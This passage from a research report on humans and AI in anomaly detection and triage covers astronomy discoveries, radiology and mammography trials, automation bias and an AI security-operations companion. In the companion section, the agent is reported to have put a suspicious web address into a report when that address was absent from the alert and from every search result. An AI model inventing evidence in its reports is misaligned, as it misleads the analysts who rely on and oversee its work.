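The same paper weakens the case for a uniquely human ability, because it reports that the cloud clearly stands out as unusual in the survey's brightness measurements. It was about 19 times as bright through the green filter as through the red one. A program could have searched for such colours, but someone would have had to think of doing so and then inspect the results. Once astronomers knew what to look for, a systematic search found more than forty similar clouds, according to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014).

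The other discovery came from the Kepler space telescope, which measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars, mostly every half hour, for four years. Software searched the records for the regular dips in brightness that planets cause when they pass in front of their stars. Volunteers in the Planet Hunters project also looked at the records, 30 days at a time. In the first quarter's data, they called the star KIC 8462852 "bizarre" because it had dimmed by 0.5% for four days. It later dimmed by as much as 22%, at irregular intervals.

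Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues (2015), in *Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852*, think most automated searches would have missed the star because its dips in brightness don't repeat regularly. They ruled out instrument faults and found that most of the explanations they considered had trouble fitting the data. It took astronomers with several telescopes to establish that the dips were real but unexplained. By 2018 the best explanation was ordinary dust.

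Boyajian and colleagues then searched the Kepler data for any star that had dimmed by more than 10% for at least about two and a half hours. The search produced over a thousand candidates. Nearly all were eclipsing pairs, spotted stars or data faults, and none closely resembled KIC 8462852. That star's own dips easily meet this test, so a very simple program could have listed it for people to check, but nobody had written one before the volunteers found the star.

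*Systematic Serendipity* (Giles and Walkowicz, 2018) tested whether software could find KIC 8462852 without a rule designed for it. The method summarised each star's brightness record for a three-month quarter as 60 numbers, then flagged stars that had fewer than about 60 close neighbours by these measures and were not on the edge of a dense cluster. It flagged KIC 8462852 in both quarters with large dips in brightness and in neither of the two quiet quarters.

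That is a success, but Giles and Walkowicz chose the quarters knowing where the dips were. They did not test the first quarter, in which volunteers had noticed a dip of only 0.5%. The method also flagged between 4,866 and 5,879 stars in each quarter, including data faults and ordinary stars at the edges of clusters. They acknowledge that the method cannot predict which of the flagged stars will be interesting.

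### The gorilla in the lung scans

The best-known evidence that people are poor at noticing novelty is an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 (83%) missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training missed it too.

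Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while attending to something else. People also miss targets that seldom appear, but that is a different problem, because a radiologist who rarely sees a nodule still knows to look for one. The sample was only 24 radiologists, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 95%.

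Radiologists can also fail to report unexpected findings that, unlike the gorilla, matter medically. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review a later study in which fifty radiologists again searched for lung nodules, but the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the fifty, 33 did not report the breast mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues caution that noticing one problem may have changed the chance of noticing the other, and that many medical studies of this effect are small.

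### What the viewers were trying to do

Task instructions seem to explain much of the difference between the radiologists and the volunteers. The radiologists were looking for a narrow target unrelated to the gorilla. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab was visible at the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched.

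Expertise can make people better or worse at noticing the unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional analysts missed a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint-matching task more often than novices did. They think this reflects the experts' skill at filtering out irrelevant detail. But in a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. A likely reason is that a gun is relevant to an officer's work, whereas a gorilla is irrelevant to matching fingerprints. Experience may therefore make people better at noticing surprises related to what they know, and worse at noticing others.

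According to *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop* (2011), van Arkel also had a task, which was to classify the spiral galaxy next to the cloud. Judging a galaxy's shape means looking at the whole picture, and the project, like Planet Hunters, had a forum where volunteers could ask about anything odd. Even so, a later review, *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), notes that van Arkel was not the first volunteer to see the cloud, but was the first to ask about it.

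A group can notice something that almost all of its members miss. In the largest gorilla study in the medical review, an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, only 4.9% reported the gorilla in a chest X-ray. If each viewer has a 5% chance of reporting the gorilla, the chance that at least one of 30 independent viewers reports it is 79%. An ordinary triage queue shows each item to only one analyst, so the chance stays at 5%.

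### AnomalyMatch and the Hubble archive

Software can now take over much of the search for anomalies. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) used the European Space Agency's AnomalyMatch to search 99.6 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in two and a half days. At one second per image, a person working eight hours every day would need about nine and a half years.

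O'Ryan and Gómez began with three labelled images of planet-forming disks seen edge-on and a set of ordinary images. They used active learning, labelling some of the highest-scoring images after each round. In the early rankings they found merging galaxies and gravitational lenses, in which a galaxy's gravity bends light from behind it. They added these to the training set, which changed the purpose of the search. The set grew to 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images.

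They then inspected the 5,000 highest-scoring images. Many showed the same object, and removing duplicates left 1,339. O'Ryan classified these by eye and with the help of databases of published research:

| Result of the review | Objects |
|---|---|
| Merging or interacting galaxies | 629 |
| Gravitational lenses | 140 |
| Ordinary galaxies or image faults | 163 |
| Impossible to classify | 43 |
| Everything else | 364 |

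The paper says 810 of the 1,339 objects do not appear in the scientific literature. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) reports more than 1,300 true anomalies, more than 800 of them undocumented. These counts are somewhat too high because they include the objects that O'Ryan judged ordinary. Without those objects, there are about 1,176 anomalies, and the paper's breakdown by type suggests that about 750 of them were undocumented, even though astronomers have used the archive for decades.

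Most of the finds resembled something that a person had already labelled. Mergers made up nearly half of the training anomalies and nearly half of the results. The software also gave high scores to lensed quasars, in which gravity makes one quasar appear as several points of light, before anyone had given it an example. This is the best evidence that it could find things unlike its training examples, although all five lensed quasars in the final list were already in the literature. The 43 unclassifiable objects are better candidates for something new to astronomers. The software put them on the list, but neither it nor O'Ryan could identify them.

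The reviewers looked at 0.005% of the images, so nobody knows how many anomalies the software ranked too low. O'Ryan and Gómez describe some likely gaps. The image processing was not designed to bring out faint features, and the software gave low scores to objects that filled the whole frame. They also trained it to give low scores to dense star fields, so it would also give low scores to unusual objects that looked like dense star fields.

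### Language-model agents and unfamiliar cases

The argument that a filter has nothing to go on outside its training examples is weaker for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent has general knowledge about lathes and dental firms and can look up missing information, but this doesn't establish whether it can detect a case that fits no pattern.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 relevant studies. In one, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91% of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. Another tested models on the steps of a real analyst's job, from sorting reports to searching further and writing up the findings, and none did acceptable work on complex descriptions of attackers. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that people keep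 responsibility for verification, reporting and decision support.

Neither study tests novelty directly, since a difficult case can still be familiar. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4o. The alert-triage system AIDA succeeded on a second recording with different attacks, which suggests that an agent's skill can carry over to new cases. But Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agents only when no opponent was trying to mislead them, and in security and intelligence work, opponents are the main source of new patterns. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether analysts still have an advantage over the best agents on unfamiliar cases.

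### An analyst can't notice what the filter hides

Even if people are better than machines at recognising novelty, an analyst can recognise it only in items the filter lets through. If the filter lets through 5% of items of some new kind, the analyst will catch at most 5% of them, however well trained.

The volunteers did not have this problem. Planet Hunters showed people every star's record, whether or not the software had found a planet there, and van Arkel was not working from a queue of suspicious galaxies. Both discoveries are evidence of what people can do with unfiltered data, which analysts working from a triage queue do not see. Kepler's data had been filtered at an earlier stage, however, because the spacecraft sent back data only for stars chosen in advance, about 30% of the roughly half a million that were bright enough. If one of the others dimmed as strangely as KIC 8462852,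 nobody can go back and find it. Similarly, an organisation that deletes the data its filter rejects cannot later search it for anything the filter missed.

Access to the pile helps only if analysts are free to notice things. Suppose the pile contains 100 items of a new kind and analysts read a random 1% of it. If they recognise nine in ten of the new items they read, the chance of catching at least one is about 60%. If they are busy with a narrow checklist and notice only one in six, the share of radiologists who noticed the gorilla, the chance falls to about 15%.

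A capable reasoner could search the discard pile itself, and for outliers this is a strong reply. If the pile held a million items a day and a detector flagged 4% of them, close to Giles and Walkowicz's rate, no team could read the resulting 40,000 items. An agent that cost 11 cents an item, as AIDA did, could examine them all for $4,400 a day. But if it wrongly escalated 1.2% of them, as AIDA did, analysts would receive about 480 false alarms a day, nearly all that a team able to read 500 items a day could handle. The false-alarm rate could well be higher for items chosen because they look odd.

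The reply is weaker for changes of meaning, because the dental firm's new form would not be among the 40,000. To find it, the agent would have to check ordinary-looking items against outside sources, such as a register of company owners, and somebody would have to decide which ones are worth checking. Having a person read a random sample of the pile is inefficient, but the sample does not depend on the reasoner's measure of what is unusual.

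## Does the pair do better than the analyst or the machine alone?

An analyst and a reasoner that make different mistakes can in principle correct each other. Complementarity means that the pair performs better than either does alone. This is harder to achieve than improving the analyst's performance, because a weak analyst working with an excellent machine may improve a great deal and still do worse than the machine alone.

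### The arithmetic of disagreement

Take a set of yes-or-no cases on which a machine is right 90% of the time and a person 80% of the time, with independent errors:

- Both are right on 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of cases.
- Only the machine is right on 0.90 × 0.20 = 18%.
- Only the person is right on 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%.
- Both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

The analyst and the machine disagree on 26% of cases. When they agree, the pair has no reason to change the answer, so its accuracy depends on how it resolves the disagreements. If it chooses the right answer in a share *q* of these, its accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26*q*. That is better than the machine's 90% only if *q* is above 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, and better than the analyst's accuracy if *q* is above about 31%. A pair that tossed a coin over each disagreement would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analyst but worse than the machine.

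The threshold is 69% because the machine is right in 69% of the disagreements, so a pair that always sided with it would only match its accuracy. The person adds accuracy only by overruling the machine, and only if this corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Suppose the person correctly overrules the machine in half of the 8% of cases where only the person was right. This adds four percentage points, but wrongly overruling the machine in 4% of cases, out of the 18% where only the machine was right, would cancel the gain.

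If a machine has accuracy *m* and a less accurate person has accuracy *h*, the pair does better than the machine alone only when the share of disagreements it settles correctly exceeds *m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]. This threshold rises as the machine improves. With a 98% accurate machine and an 80% accurate person, the pair must settle more than 92% of disagreements correctly, and settling all of them correctly would add only 1.6 percentage points to the machine's accuracy.

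Correlated errors make the task even harder. In the table, the two accuracies stay at 90% and 80%, and only the share of cases that both parties get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Disagree | Disagreements the pair must settle correctly to match the machine | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 98% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |

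In the last row, the person makes every mistake the machine makes, so the pair can't beat the machine. Errors can overlap because both rely on the same misleading document, or because the person sees the machine's answer first and leans towards it. The two then disagree less often, which may look like good teamwork.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure for triage. If 0.2% of records matter, a reasoner that dismisses everything is 99.8% accurate. A fair comparison must measure recall and false alarms separately. If analysts never see the records the reasoner dismisses, the pair's recall can't exceed the reasoner's.

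### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the machine alone and the pair. To compare results on different scales, the paper divides each difference in average score by the standard deviation, a measure called Hedges' *g*. On average, pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the machine alone, whichever did better.

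Pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the machine, but fell 0.54 below the machine alone when the machine was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which the tasks differed but the interface, participant pool and machine accuracy stayed the same. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures using the formula for disagreements, assuming independent errors.

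| Task | Machine | Person | Pair | Disagreements to settle correctly to match the better party | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | 61% | 86% |

People judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance on their own, and only a little better than chance when settling disagreements with the machine. Overlapping errors would change the numbers in the last two columns, but the pair would still beat the better of the two working alone on birds and not on reviews.

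Comparing pairs with the better party is slightly unfair to pairs, because the higher of two noisy scores is partly higher by luck, and an organisation has to choose between person and machine before it knows the scores. Still, this bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54. Pairs also did worse on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options as they do in triage, than on open-ended creative tasks such as writing.

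Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results, about 9%, could be used for the second comparison, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Without that measurement, a study can show that AI helps people but can't test whether people improve on the AI's performance.

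Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the machine handled different parts of a task. Gains over unaided people were larger when the machine gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no clear effect of explanations. The experiments were very different, so something else about them may explain these patterns. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

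The 2026 analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models that are now outdated. Stronger models should improve more on what people achieve alone, but they should also make it harder for the pair to beat both the analyst and the machine. The more accurate the machine is, the more often the analyst must settle disagreements correctly for the pair to outperform it.

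*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a medical trial in which physicians with access to a model did only slightly better than physicians without it, and much worse than the model alone. Working through written cases, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The gap may be smaller with real patients, because written cases suit a model: somebody has already gathered the facts.

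*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result in computer security. In the study, 34 people judged whether emails were attempts to steal information, and 24 people judged whether samples of network traffic came from intrusions. None of the 24 was a professional security analyst. Each person worked on some cases alone and on others with a language model. The scores below are F1.

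| Task | Model alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network traffic | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Both pairs did better than the analyst or the model alone, but the experiment used only six emails and four traffic samples. The model's score on traffic is what it would get by catching one of the two intrusions and raising no false alarms. If it had caught the other too, it would have scored 1.00, well above the pair's score. Everyone in the traffic task also worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

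Across both tasks, people corrected 28 wrong answers after good advice from the model and changed 8 right answers to wrong ones after bad advice, so the advice helped overall. They also rejected good advice and kept a wrong answer 14 times. If they had accepted all of the good advice, they would have corrected 42 wrong answers instead of 28.

Working with a machine may help experienced analysts more with writing than with deciding. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries could become more readable and more consistent, with less effort.

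### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest test of machine triage in real use comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

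1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software's marks on suspicious spots stayed hidden until they had read the images.
4. If an examination was in roughly the top 1% for risk, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

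The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
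|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the true difference could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer.

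Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers known after two years. That total was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers. With AI support, 76 more cancers were found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Apart from chance, the difference of 65 must consist of cancers that would not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early may have made them easier to treat, or some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

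MASAI shows that software and usually one radiologist did better than two radiologists. It can't show whether they also did better than the software alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read that way. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software affected only how much attention each one received. The result therefore strongly supports using a machine to distribute people's attention, but gives much weaker support for letting it dismiss items without human review.

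The radiologists often overruled the software. It put 655 examinations in the highest-risk group, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women, although they had been told to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. Overruling the software kept false alarms down, but researchers would need to follow the health of those 400 women to learn how often the radiologists were right.

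Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* note that the trial tested one AI product and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. The software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version with a newer one on earlier mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. An upgrade would therefore send more of the cancers people can already find to a second reader, but not more of those they miss.

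### An AI companion in a university SOC

Security teams have no trial like MASAI. In the review by Ndichu and colleagues, few studies tested a system in a working SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed field studies since then. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working as analysts in a large university's SOC and built an AI "companion" for the job. Other experienced analysts could use it during the last four months.

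The companion is a language-model agent that investigates tickets, the SOC's records of alerts, one at a time. It looks up outside addresses in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal computer involved, finds the computer's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Its tools can only read data, so it can't close a ticket or disable an account. A bad investigation wastes time but doesn't change the university's systems. Analysts can edit the instructions that set the order of its searches and the layout of its reports.

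Banstola and colleagues compared the companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets. Three analysts had handled 100 of them.

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft text | 98 | 91% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

The analysts often accepted the companion's research but rejected its judgment. It called 40 tickets uncertain, and they closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The alert looks odd on its own, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set up such connections. The companion had no tool for checking how common this was. An instruction or a record of past tickets could supply that knowledge, so the analysts may not keep this advantage.

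A high rate of reuse doesn't show that the drafts were accurate, because text from a wrong draft also goes into the final report if the analyst believes it. The analysts had read the companion's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement is not an independent check. They also chose which tickets to give the companion, and may have avoided those it would handle badly.

The same problem affects the finding about edited instructions. A typical draft kept 98% of its text when the analyst had written the instructions, compared with 70% under the original ones. The analysts may have improved the investigations, or they may have made the drafts look more like their own reports, which would make a draft easier to sign whether or not it was right.

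Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket. Nobody had recorded how long tickets took by hand, so they relied on what the analysts had said in interviews:

| Analyst | Estimated time by hand | Median time with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10–20 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| A3 | About 15 minutes for a usual ticket | 7.6 minutes |
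| A5 | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one | 20.6 minutes |

For the first analyst, the saving could be anything from 1% to 50%, depending on which end of the estimate is right. The third analyst may have become slower if most of the tickets were routine. The recorded times include interruptions, so the true savings could be larger than they look. But people are often poor at estimating how long a task takes, and the analysts may have had harder tickets in mind than those they gave the companion. A fair test would randomly assign similar tickets to be done with or without the companion, and time both groups.

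In an earlier study, analysts used language models in a more limited way. Singh and colleagues followed 45 SOC analysts for ten months and collected 3,090 queries, or about seven per analyst per month. According to Hahn and colleagues, the analysts used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands, scripts and log data, but also to improve their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. An analyst who asks what a command does already has a question in mind and can test the answer against the rest of the case, while one who opens the companion's report starts from a finished conclusion. Starting from the report saves more work but leaves less room for independent judgment. Neither study measured whether analysts caught more attacks.

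### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether people see the AI's result before making their own judgment affects how much they can add. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, in which radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the first judgments independent, which should lead to more useful disagreements. Yet according to Hernström and colleagues, this study and one from Hungary found only 4–5% more cancers with AI and a single radiologist than with ordinary double reading.

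MASAI's 29% may reflect different software, but Hernström and colleagues also credit the visible risk score, which was meant to make radiologists look harder at high-risk images and be less suspicious of low-risk ones. Because the marks were hidden, radiologists first searched each image without them. Showing the score but hiding the marks may explain how the trial got some of the benefit of the machine's advice without losing the benefit of a fresh look. No trial has yet compared the two arrangements with the same software.

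People also settle disagreements better when they can check the evidence easily. For its first four weeks, the SOC companion reported its findings only as text, and the analysts used it on just three tickets. They didn't trust the text, even when it was correct, because a language model can invent a search result. The developers then had the software take a screenshot of each page it looked up. Analysts used the companion on 105 tickets over the following two months and kept at least some of the screenshots for 90% of those tickets. The increase may partly reflect growing familiarity, but the researchers saw attitudes change as soon as the screenshots appeared.

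A screenshot proves that a threat database flagged an address, but not that the flag justifies the verdict. Screenshots also don't help an analyst catch invented details that have no screenshot. In one report, the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. People probably had even less to check with fake hotel reviews, which may be another reason those pairs did badly.

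The third difference is whether anyone later learns the right answer. In breast screening, a biopsy usually shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry records many of the cases that radiologists missed. This feedback may have helped the MASAI radiologists learn when to trust the software. Among the first 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. Calculated from the final totals, the rates among women who joined later were roughly 7.2 and 4.5. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists improved with practice and with feedback on the women they recalled, though a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

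A SOC has no registry of missed intrusions. On seven of the 108 tickets, the companion's verdict was "malicious" but the analyst closed the case as harmless. Banstola and colleagues found that the companion was clearly wrong on one of the seven and concluded that the other six were judgment calls.

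## Why do analysts over-rely on the machine, and what reduces it?

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's incorrect output when the person could have caught the error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as a behavior rather than a feeling. An analyst may distrust a tool and still accept its output because forty tickets are waiting.

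When an analyst accepts a wrong verdict from the machine, the log entry looks the same whatever the cause. The analyst may have given the machine's suggestion too much weight (automation bias), settled on the first answer they saw (anchoring), stopped expecting to find anything, or lost the skill to judge the case. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another.

### Following wrong advice

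The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
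|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with bad suggestions. Good suggestions may have improved accuracy, so the gap in accuracy between mammograms with good and bad suggestions may overstate the harm done by bad ones. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than a working product would have.

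Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025). When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers, but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The study had only nine readers.

A machine can also mislead analysts when it fails to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but the result is directly relevant to triage, where an unflagged item can look as if somebody has checked it.

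People may not over-rely on machines any more than they do on human experts. In another experiment, physicians received wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups.

### Seeing the verdict first

People agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). Hiding the machine's verdict until the analyst has judged the case should therefore weaken this anchoring, but an analyst who trusts the machine more than their own judgment can still switch to its verdict afterwards.

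In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reconsidered. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it over their first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The AI's answer may have reassured them without making them look at the image again.

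### Why people miss rare items

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people search much less accurately when targets are rare. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they flag an item. Suppose an analyst forms an impression of how suspicious each item is, and these impressions average 0 for harmless items and 3 for important ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. An analyst who flags everything above 1.5 misses 7% of the important items and wrongly flags 7% of the harmless ones. If the threshold rises to 2.5, the analyst misses 31% and wrongly flags 0.6%, even though they can still tell the two kinds apart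 as well as before.

This shift can be sensible. Among 10,000 items of which 100 matter, the higher threshold adds 24 misses and removes 600 false alarms, which reduces total harm unless a miss does more than about 25 times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss does 100 times the harm, as in the earlier triage example, the best threshold is almost exactly 1.5 again.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals showed no detectable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

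The shift was also larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Few analysts get feedback this quickly, so the problem may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. Analysts also need feedback to learn when the reasoner is wrong, so withholding it would be a poor remedy.

A rival explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, breaks should help more than changing what people expect. But inattention should also make people worse at telling targets from non-targets, and Caruso and colleagues found no clear sign of that.

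People seem to miss extremely rare items even more often. Players of a search game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

A filter partly protects analysts from this effect because it makes important items more common in the queue than in the raw stream. But as the reasoner improves, its mistakes become the rare items that analysts have to find. If ten of the 1,000 verdicts an analyst checks are wrong, the analyst is searching for errors at 1% prevalence.

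### Ignoring a machine that is right

Analysts can also reject or overlook good advice, which researchers call disuse. One cause is alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of a tool that could cause it. Sánchez reports that in a validation across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of the model's alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A doctor who learned to dismiss the alerts would usually be right, but would eventually dismiss a real one. The validation did not measure how often doctors ignored the alerts.

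Annoyance may also affect how people use the machine. In a Norwegian trial of software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), experienced doctors found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

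Attempts to reduce over-reliance can also increase disuse, in which analysts reject the machine's right answers. Suppose that a machine is wrong on 5% of cases and that a new procedure leads analysts to catch an extra 20% of its errors. That corrects 1 case in 100. If analysts also reject an extra 3% of its right answers, they lose almost 3 right answers per 100 cases, but the procedure would still look successful in a test that measured only over-reliance. At this error rate, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the procedure helps only when the extra share of errors caught is more than 19 times the extra share of right answers rejected.

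### Does skill fade?

The most direct evidence for loss of skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

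The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. Patients differed between the two periods, and some differences could remain after the researchers' adjustments. Seasonal variation is another possible cause. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they had grown used to a machine alerting them.

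Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

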